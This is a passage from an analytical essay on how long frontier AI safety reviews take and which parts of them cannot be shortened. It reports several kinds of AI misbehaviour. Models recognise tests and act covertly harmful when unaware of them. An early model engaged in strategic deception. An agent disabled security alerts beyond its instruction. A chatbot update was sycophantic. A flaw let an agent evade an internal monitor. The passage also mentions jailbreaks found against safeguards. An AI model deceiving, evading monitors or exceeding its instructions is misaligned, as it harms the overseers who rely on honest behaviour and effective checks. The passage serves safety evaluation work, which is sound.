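People must also check the numbers that a fast suite produces. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra from launch day. Copies up to 3.11 p.m. gave the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2 per cent. By 5.20 p.m. that figure had changed to 2 per cent, and the figure for its predecessor had changed from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimates. Nobody's safety depended on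 the hallucination rate, but a judgement about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can depend on a number computed just as hastily.

### What single-prompt tests miss

The easiest test to automate has one question and one answer. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* argued that such tests give a poor picture of how a model behaves in use. Kumari describes one of its examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each of the user's questions looks harmless, but together they amount to preparing a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its answers in the conversation is inappropriate.

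Handling a whole conversation properly is much harder than handling a single message. If a model handles 99 per cent of messages properly and its mistakes are independent, about 18 per cent of 20-message conversations will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰). Users who are trying to extract something also adapt. Cisco, which sells security products, attacked 15 flagship models from five developers. Single-message attacks succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could adapt over several messages, the range was 8 to 88 per cent.

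Anthropic also criticises scoring a model by how often it refuses, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well without helping people who need it. The company wants tests to count both harmful answers and needless refusals, and it wants people to check the AI judges that score the answers. Those judges sometimes pass an answer that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning. They also tend to favour longer answers and models made by the same company as the judge.

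Better tests need not take longer to run, since machines can hold the conversations overnight. Most of the extra work is in designing the scenarios and comparing the judges with human experts, which a developer can do in advance. But each conversation takes more computing than a single question, so testers tend to run fewer of them. Anthropic's guidance for researchers, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-message tests and 100 for complex conversations. If a model passes all 100, its true failure rate could still be about 3 per cent.

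### Moving risk work ahead of training

SaferAI, a French AI risk management organisation, has the most detailed plan for starting early. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of harm it commits not to exceed. Ideally a regulator would set the tolerance, as American aviation authorities do when they allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Experts then write out the steps by which a model could contribute to harm and estimate the probability of each.

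The developer derives two kinds of measurement from these estimates. Key risk indicators, such as a score on hacking tasks, are proxies for the danger, and key control indicators, such as the share of dangerous requests that the filters block, for the protection. The tolerance and the risk indicator together determine the lowest acceptable value of the control indicator.

As an invented example, suppose a developer will tolerate one successful attack a year that would not have happened without its model. It expects criminals to make 1,000 serious attempts to use the model. Its experts think that a model scoring above 60 on the hacking tasks would, without safeguards, turn one attempt in 20 into a successful attack. That would mean 50 attacks, so the safeguards must block 98 per cent of attempts. If one attempt in 10 would succeed with a model scoring above 80, the safeguards must block 99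 per cent. The developer can work this out and build the filters before training begins. Once the model exists, staff measure its score and look up the protection it needs. If they can't reach that level, Campos and colleagues want development to stop until they can.

The one-in-20 figure is the weak point. Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts, who might judge, for example, which tasks a model would have to solve before a criminal group became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company. The surveys would make the figure explicit and let outsiders dispute it, but it would still be a guess. The plan also relies on scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources used in training and a model's performance, to predict which safeguards a model will need. But Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most earlier releases, and OpenAI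 did not decide that Astra might be Critical until it had tested the model.

Campos and colleagues leave measuring the risk indicators and open-ended red-teaming until after training starts. In the red-teaming, testers look for dangers that the early analysis left out. In their example, a risk analysis might have assumed that a model could help with a biological weapon only through knowledge it learned in training, but a model that can take in very long documents lets a user supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

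*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from SaferAI's plan. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34 per cent. Most developers scored close to zero on commitments to find previously unknown risks. The scores reflect SaferAI's own idea of good practice and cover only written commitments, so a developer may do more than it has promised. Much of the early work that SaferAI recommends doesn't require a finished model, so the release schedule doesn't explain why a developer hasn't done it.

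### Analysing only what has changed

A developer can save more time by reusing conclusions about the previous model. Safety engineers do this too, after working out which earlier conclusions a change affects. A frontier developer needs a rule for deciding when the old analysis no longer applies, and these rules have become less exact. Early rules used effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

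| Rule | What calls for a new assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Effective compute more than doubles, or researchers make a major algorithmic advance |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Effective compute grows sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress accumulate |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Effective compute grows fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and better elicitation accumulate |
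| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a change in deployment that makes the old report inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly significant gain in ability |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the old justification, such as further training or new tools |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A model significantly more capable than those it has analysed in public |

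Compute thresholds went out of favour because developers became able to improve a model without a major training run, so compute was no longer a good guide to how much the model had changed. The later rules depend on judgement. OpenAI's is awkward to apply because the company can discover that an update is unexpectedly capable only by testing it. In practice, a quick automated test suite has to run on every update to determine which ones get the slower review.

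The EU code is the strictest about what a developer may carry over. It allows lighter treatment, including an exemption from outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model may not score more than negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no change in its design, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. Almost any real upgrade in a dangerous field would fail these conditions. Developers must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

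The choice of comparison matters more than the wording of the rule. For example, a developer might fully analyse a model in March, when it scores 50 on a set of hacking tasks. Its experts believe the danger becomes serious at 70, and its rule is to carry out a full analysis whenever a score rises by eight points or more.

| Release | Score | Rise since the previous release | Rise since the last full analysis |
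|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50 | – | – |
| May | 56 | 6 | 6 |
| July | 61 | 5 | 11 (new full analysis) |
| September | 68 | 7 | 7 |
| November | 74 | 6 | 13 (new full analysis) |

If the developer compares each model with the one before it, no update reaches eight points, and in November it releases a model above the danger level while relying on an analysis from March. If it instead compares each model with the last one it fully analysed, it carries out two full reviews in four updates, and the second finds that the model is above the danger level. Anthropic's 2024 policy used the second method.

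A score doesn't reflect every risk that accumulates. Suppose that in May the developer also gives the model internet access, and a short analysis finds this acceptable because a model scoring 56 can't do much harm with it. Analysts reviewing the November changes would have no reason to examine internet access, which stayed the same, even though the original justification for accepting it no longer holds.

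Anthropic's review of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how hard it is to tell when gradual gains add up to a large one. Teams of scientists wrote reports with the model's help, and graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the company's second biology threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what score would have been high enough. He thinks one of these modest steps will eventually matter a great deal and doubts that the method will show it in advance.

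Anthropic has argued from continuity in an appendix to a risk report, where it describes how Claude Opus 4.6 resembles earlier models. Resemblance is evidence because a model developed in small steps from a well-studied one is less likely to have new hidden traits. But OpenAI warns that the evidence behind its confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

Safeguards also change between releases, and a small repair can need a complete retest. Before GPT-5.5's release, AISI found a universal jailbreak in the model's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red-teaming, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's account of it.

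### Safety cases that stay up to date

The forgotten internet access in the example is a record-keeping failure, and a safety case can prevent it if the developer links every claim to the facts it rests on. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Carmen Cârlan, Francesca Gomez and colleagues, proposes a system for this that borrows from the makers of self-driving cars. Each claim has measurable indicators, and when one moves outside its limits, the software reopens the claim and everything that depends on it. In the example, the claim "internet access is acceptable" would carry the condition "hacking score below 60", and the software would reopen the claim when the July score broke that condition.

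They tried the idea on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, not on a real release, and they stress that the first version of the argument still has to be right. The system is also much quicker at finding a broken claim than at replacing it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could have used software of this kind to reopen every claim that assumed Astra was below Critical, but its staff would still have had to find a new argument.

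### What happened when safety engineers went agile

Engineers in other fields have tried for more than a decade to fit safety work into short rounds. In Norway, the researchers Geir Hanssen, Tor Stålhane and Thor Myklebust adapted Scrum, the most widely used agile method, into SafeScrum. A Scrum team works through a list of requirements in sprints, which usually last two to four weeks. In SafeScrum the team keeps a second list for safety requirements and links each one to the functions that could affect it, so a programmer who changes a function can see which safety requirements to test again.

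Hanssen and colleagues followed a team at Autronica, a Norwegian maker of fire-detection systems, that used the method under IEC 61508. The team added a quality-assurance role, which made compliance checks part of each sprint. Brian Fitzgerald and colleagues found a similar arrangement in 2013 at QUMAS, which sells software to regulated industries. Its quality staff checked the work after every sprint, and the links from requirements to code and tests stayed current. Under the older method, a company might discover a gap in its evidence only at the end of a project.

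But SafeScrum covers only the writing of the software. The hazard analysis of the whole system and the resulting safety requirements come before the first sprint, and validation of the complete system and the final independent assessment come after the last one. Lise Tordrup Heeager and Peter Axel Nielsen reviewed the research in 2018 and found recurring problems with documentation, requirements, the life cycle and testing. They thought the links between these areas mattered even more, since a late change to a requirement also affects the documents and the tests.

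Reports from industry are similar. In 2019, Jan-Philipp Steghöfer and colleagues questioned three car industry experts, who said that companies struggled to certify a product in increments. Gibrail Islam and Tim Storer interviewed staff at an avionics company and called for research to bring the pace of agile and safety-critical work closer together. Yang Wang and colleagues used STPA within Scrum in a one-year student project at Stuttgart, where one problem was the time pressure on working out safety requirements.

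This evidence is modest because the studies are mostly small, the inventors of a method often evaluated it themselves, and none of the studies compared accident rates. It supports the claim that much of the checking and paperwork can keep up with short cycles. Keeping up would be harder for a frontier developer, which can't confine the effects of further training the way a programmer can usually confine the effects of a sprint.

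Lean production also lets workers stop the line. On Toyota's assembly line, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't fix it before the car reaches the end of the work station, the line stops. Workers don't need to prove that the defect is serious. A similar rule for releases would let any evaluator halt one and require managers to give a reason for restarting it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the developers' public frameworks mention pausing a model without specifying who can do it, and the rule would fill that gap, one of several they found.

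Stopping work can be more disruptive at an AI developer than at Toyota, where a stop usually lasts moments and holds up one section of the line, so a false alarm does little harm. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days. An engineer who might idle thousands of chips over a false alarm will hesitate, so the rule works only if managers treat false alarms as normal. Frequent small checks help because they make it more likely that a stop comes early and affects one experiment instead of a launch.

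### How much of the analysis AI can do

All these methods still leave work for people, and developers hope to give more of it to AI. They have succeeded where results are easy to check. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. It built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic judged its own success, but the task suits automation because a tester can confirm a successful attack by running it again.

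Choosing what to investigate is harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher who was strongly confident after the discussion had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

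The models had to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 per cent of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers agree 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With 92 pairs, only scores above about 60 or below about 40 are unlikely to be due to luck. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed at random, the best would have scored about 60 on average.

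There are signs that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It scored 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting and 60 at its highest. It agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which leaves only about four correct choices among the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to choose the proposal that kept most closely to the question, although their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to judge on that basis. A model with the same habit doing hazard analysis would answer the question it was given without considering whether it was the right one.

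The 77 per cent agreement among researchers comes from the pairs where agreement was easiest to reach. Before the discussions, and without the filter for confidence, they agreed 53 per cent of the time. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise both the researchers' and the models' scores.

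Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, scoring near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of autonomous work. Skill at such work does not seem to give a model this kind of judgement. Developers can already have models search for known kinds of failure. If they also let a model decide which dangers to investigate in the few days available, they will need a way to tell when it has chosen badly, and their own experts often disagree about the right choice.

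## Which parts of the analysis cannot be shortened

Even if a developer could run thousands of AI analysts whose judgement matched that of its best staff, part of the work before a release would still take as long as it does now. The case for fast analysis depends on how large that part is and how much of it the developer can do before the final checkpoint exists.

### A formula for the schedule

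Let *S* be the days of work that must run in sequence, *P* the days of work that people or machines can divide among themselves, and *k* the number of parallel streams. The total time is then

*T* = *S* + *P*/*k*

A hypothetical review might have 60 days of work that can be divided, such as running evaluations and reading transcripts, and 20 days of work that must be done in sequence.

| Parallel streams (*k*) | Sequential days | Divided days | Total days |
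|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| 60 | 20 | 1 | 21 |

The total never falls below 20 days. Going from one stream to ten saves 54 days, and going from ten to 60 saves only five more. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967.

The formula underestimates how long a team of people takes, because they also have to keep one another informed. If each stream adds 0.6 days of coordination, the total is *S* + *P*/*k* + 0.6*k*. Tripling the team from 10 streams to 30 then lengthens the review from 32 days to 40.

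A developer can also shorten the review window by doing some of the sequential work before the final checkpoint exists. If 12 of the 20 sequential days can be moved this way, a review with ten streams needs a window of 14 days, although the work still takes 26.

### How many trials a rare failure needs

The number of trials needed to detect a failure grows very quickly as the failure gets rarer. Testing can therefore be hard to shorten, even though it seems the easiest work to divide because machines can run any number of trials in parallel.

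Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of tasks. The chance that it gets through one task without failing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence need so many trials that a model with failure rate *p* would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Solving for *p* gives the rule of 3/*n* for the highest plausible failure rate.

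For an agent that works on each task for eight hours, the numbers are as follows.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time with 1,000 tasks at once | Time with 100,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 day | 8 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 days | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,000 days | 10 days |

A developer with enough chips could, in theory, rule out a one-in-a-million failure in ten days. It would need 24 million hours of agent work, which would cost $120 million at an assumed $5 an hour, as well as three million tasks that resemble real use and a reliable way to grade them.

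The table also assumes that no trial fails. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit in the second row, would still have about a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. After one failure, the testers need about 47,000 trials in all, with no second failure, to support the same claim. If the developer instead fixes the fault by further training, the model has changed and the count starts again.

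Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that standard statistical methods require an infeasible amount of testing for life-critical software. To support the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand computers running day and night more than 340 years.

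Butler and Finelli also examined two ways round the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the decline in failures as engineers fix bugs, but they too need excessive testing to support such a claim. Running several separately written programs side by side helps only if they fail independently, and testers can't establish that for such rare failures. A frontier developer relies on something like the growth argument when it cites a fall in misbehaviour from one model to the next. That trend is encouraging but doesn't show the current rate.

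Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which considers how well a failure-free record predicts future reliability. If every failure rate is assumed to be equally likely before testing, then after *n* trials without a failure, the chance that the next *m* will also be failure-free is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). When *m* equals *n*, this is about one half, so a model that has completed 30,000 test tasks without a failure has about an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one. If customers give it 300,000 tasks in its first week, the chance of a week without a failure is about 9 per cent.

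A developer usually knows more than that, since it has studied earlier models and knows something about how it trained this one. Better starting knowledge supports a stronger claim from the same tests. Aviation depends on this, because nobody flies an airliner for a billion hours before certifying it, and most of the confidence comes from analysing the design. Frontier developers have no comparable design to analyse, so they have to rely more on tests, even for claims that tests can't support. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

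Measurement is still useful despite this limit. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A day's testing of a frontier model can easily detect failures that occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, so a developer has no excuse for not knowing about them.

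Testers can also search where failures are likely. If a failure is 1,000 times as common in tasks chosen to provoke it, 3,000 clean trials on those tasks rule out a failure rate above one in a million in ordinary use, and the testing takes a day. But the factor of 1,000 is an estimate, and if the true factor is ten, the same trials rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000.

### What the count takes for granted

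The 3/*p* rule treats test tasks as a random sample of future use. OpenAI accepts that it cannot test a model in every environment it may encounter, and relies on "proxies". In one incident it disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts. A test set could contain thousands of coding tasks but none in which an agent given that instruction also had permission to disable security alerts.

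Suppose 1 per cent of 30,000 test tasks give the agent access to email. The clean run then covers only 300 tasks with email, which rules out a failure rate above 1 in 100 for those tasks. If customers later connect most of their agents to email, the limit of 1 in 10,000 from the full run no longer applies to their use. Running the original mixture of tasks for another month would hardly help. The testers would have to guess how customers will use the model and test that.

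Attackers violate the assumption of random sampling more thoroughly, because they search for requests that work. A filter may let through only one dangerous request in a million, but once somebody finds that request, it works nearly every time and they can share it. A safeguard is therefore better measured by how much skilled effort it takes to defeat. If red-teamers fail for a week, a break probably takes more than a week of that kind of effort, but their failure is little evidence of how long someone with a new idea would need.

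The assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use has weakened most. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that awareness of being tested appeared in 1 to 2 per cent of cases with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and in 20.6 per cent with experimental models after reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed that awareness and decreased when they added it, so tests would make such a model look safer than it is.

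OpenAI has found the opposite effect in models that reasoned a great deal about how someone might be scoring them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But a developer can't correct for the error by adding a fixed margin, because it can go either way.

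It is difficult to tell which trials the model has recognised as tests. In a study of this kind of reasoning, OpenAI researchers found that by the end of reinforcement learning it had become so elaborate in some scenarios that they struggled to say whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. If testers could identify the recognised trials, they could discard them with little loss. Dropping a tenth of 30,000 trials would weaken the result only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000.

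Inventing new tests is one part of the analysis that cannot be shortened, and Apollo Research faced this problem in February 2026. Apollo's *Scheming research* records that it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo had seen no egregious misbehaviour, but the model showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments. Running the existing tests a thousand more times would have been quick, but Apollo would have learned almost nothing from it and needed new tests instead.

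### Steps that have to follow other steps

Engineers have to find a hazard before they can write a requirement against it. OpenAI's staff, for example, have to confirm a new finding from their auditor agents, then build a test for it, then run the test. If these steps take two days, four days and one day, each new hazard needs a week from discovery to result. Ten teams could handle ten hazards in that week, but they couldn't get the result for any one hazard sooner. A hazard found three days before launch will either delay the launch or go untested.

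Most hazards carry over from one model to the next, so only the analysis of new hazards has to wait for the new model. Unfortunately, those are the hazards that a jump in ability produces.

Tests of the final version can't start until that version exists. Earlier tests are useful, but they measure a different model. In May 2025, Apollo Research found that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, so Apollo's most alarming result concerned a version the public never used. Readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests to learn whether the training had worked.

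How long final testing takes depends on how often it finds a problem that requires a change. If each round takes *R* days and has a probability *q* of forcing more training, the expected testing time is *R*/(1 − *q*) days. With five-day rounds and a 50% chance of more training, that is ten days. If testing earlier checkpoints reduces the chance to 20%, the expected time falls to just over six days. The strongest argument for testing earlier checkpoints is that the developer is less likely to need several final rounds, though it still needs at least one.

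### Harms that take time to appear

Some harms are common enough to find with few trials but take time to appear. In early 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot daily. Participants who spent more time with it reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, though this finding was a correlation and lonely people may have used it more. Recruiting ten times as many participants would measure the effect more precisely, but it would still take four weeks to observe the effects of four weeks' use.

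Simulated users can replace some of this waiting, since they get through a month of conversations overnight. Testers can then see whether the answers deteriorate, but not how a month of those answers affects a person.

Harmful effects can also be delayed inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) includes a misaligned model that tries to poison its successor among the risks that arise long before release. The effect would appear only in the next model, after the developer had finished reviewing the current one.

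### Reviewers who must first learn the system

An outside reviewer needs time to learn how a company works before judging whether its safeguards work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving reviewers this time by having them work inside the developer's offices, with access to its systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

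METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The weaknesses found included a flaw in how the system identified the source of traffic. An agent could change a single setting to have its activity misclassified, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A tester with ordinary remote access to the model could have missed it even after running a million prompts.

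Reviewers had less time at OpenAI that summer, when staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they were first given two days and returned twice, for a total of six days. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, raising *k* to make up for a short *S*. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, or missing key details. The team also had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the data and request a fuller set of transcripts, and more agents don't speed up that kind of learning.

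OpenAI's November agreements allow more time. Under the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six has four months, and the work requires that long. Among other claims, the team will check whether it is true that no model ever attempted to subvert its developers' controls during internal use, as set out in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Nobody can test this on a final checkpoint, because the claim covers months of past activity. A reviewer has to know where the company keeps its records and what its monitors could have missed.

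Every reviewer has to spend some time learning the systems, so for the same total effort, a larger team has fewer person-weeks left for the assessment. Six people working for 17 weeks and 24 people working for just over four weeks both put in 102 person-weeks. If each reviewer needs four weeks to learn the systems, the smaller team has 78 person-weeks left and the larger one has six. The four weeks are an assumption, and METR's three-week visit suggests that someone with a narrow subject can learn faster.

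Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower and shorter review. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts, and safety case documents. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, and it says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It treats the pilot as preparation for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz reports that the fuller assessment should last about eight weeks and cover how evaluation results affect release decisions. Even the pilot takes nearly as long as one of OpenAI's recent release cycles.

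Working inside a company doesn't guarantee that assessors will understand it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that they can talk freely only to staff the company has approved. She says reviewers learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

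By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, complained that OpenAI had narrowed the work to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Apollo had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell where the limit lies. Researchers at Nightingale expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

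Negotiating over access uses up part of the four months. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, remembers outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access. Standard contracts agreed in advance would move these negotiations out of the assessment. Charnock and colleagues go further, proposing continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Reviewers who stayed on would learn the system once and then only have to keep up with changes. They would also already be there when something went wrong, instead of arriving weeks later and asking how the data were put together.

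### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in 2012 and received it in 2017, but the long schedule did not make up for a missing step. A new flight-control function called MCAS moved part of the aircraft's tail to push the nose down when the nose seemed to be rising too steeply. In the early design, MCAS worked only at high speed, could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and needed measurements of both the wing's angle to the airflow and the force on the aircraft to trigger it.

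In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic nose-down software, to low speeds. It raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and dropped the requirement for high g-force, so one faulty sensor could activate the software repeatedly. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had given the American regulator still used 0.6 degrees and did not account for repeated activation. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded that year that Boeing had not adequately updated the certification documents as MCAS changed. Faulty readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Neither crew could keep control, and 346 people died.

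Boeing had time for a new hazard assessment, since certification was still about a year away. Its engineers also made assumptions that a different schedule would not have corrected, chiefly that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds. The case therefore shows that a hazard assessment is valid only for the design it describes, not that five years is too short. A company can do years of sound work and then invalidate the relevant part of it with one late change.

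Boeing's engineers knew what they had changed, so they could have listed the new speeds, the new limit and the removed condition, and revisited the parts of the analysis that those changes affected. A frontier developer can't list everything that further training changed in a model, so it has more reason than Boeing had to repeat the analysis on the final version.

### The COVID-19 vaccine trials

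The vaccine trials of 2020 are a good example of a schedule shortened without cutting the part that had to take time. The fastest earlier vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to reach approval. Pfizer and BioNTech began their American trial in May 2020 and received emergency authorisation on 11 December.

The vaccine developers saved much of that time by overlapping work that companies usually do in sequence. One trial protocol covered all three phases, so the large final phase could begin in late July while researchers were still following volunteers from the first. Companies manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and accepted that they might have to throw the doses away. Regulators read data as it came in.

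The trial also had a part that could be shortened by enrolling more volunteers. Researchers needed a set number of COVID-19 cases among the volunteers to judge whether the vaccine worked, and with twice as many volunteers they would reach that number in roughly half the time. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 44,000 people. By mid-November they had counted 170 cases, of which 162 were in the placebo group.

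In October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration told COVID-19 vaccine developers that at least half the participants in the final trial phase must be followed for at least two months after their last dose. Adverse reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would cover most of them. Enrolling more volunteers could not shorten this period.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic recently adopted a fixed 14-day wait before anyone can use a newly trained frontier model for research. A fixed minimum protects the slow steps from pressure to launch, and outsiders can easily check it. But the regulator could base its two months on decades of records of when vaccine reactions begin. Frontier developers have no such records for models, so they don't know whether the harms that matter take two weeks or six months to appear, and they replace each model before anyone has studied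 it for long.

The size of the vaccine trials also limited which rare harms they could detect. About 22,000 people received the Pfizer vaccine in its trial, enough to rule out a serious reaction that affected more than about 1 in 7,000. In spring 2021, after millions of doses, health authorities identified a rare side effect that the trial had been too small to find, inflammation of the heart. Among boys of 16 and 17, the group most affected, the rate in American reports was roughly 1 in 10,000 after the second dose. Regulators had expected to miss such harms and had set up systems to look for them as the public received the vaccine.

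## Whether a failure can be put right after it happens

The vaccine regulators could tolerate missing a rare side effect because doctors would report cases and health authorities could change their advice on who should be vaccinated. A frontier developer that relies on release to reveal failures likewise needs someone to notice them and a way to withdraw or repair the model in time.

Four measures help to compare failures: how long detection took, how long reversal took after that, how much harm happened in the meantime, and what nobody could undo. A rough formula links the first three. Let *r* be the number of harmful events a day, *s* the chance that any one of them leads the developer to act, and *R* the number of days it then needs to withdraw the model. The expected number of harmful events is

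*N* = 1/*s* + *rR*

Here 1/*s* is the average number of events up to and including the one that prompts action, and *rR* is the number that happen while the developer is withdrawing the model. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice 100 times a day, one case in 100 leads to action, and withdrawal takes two days. Then *N* is 100 + 200 = 300. If the developer ignores four out of five warnings, *s* falls to 1 in 500 and *N* rises to 700. The formula assumes that events are independent. It also leaves out how severe each event is, which matters because for some harms a single event is too many.

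### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with an updated version. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

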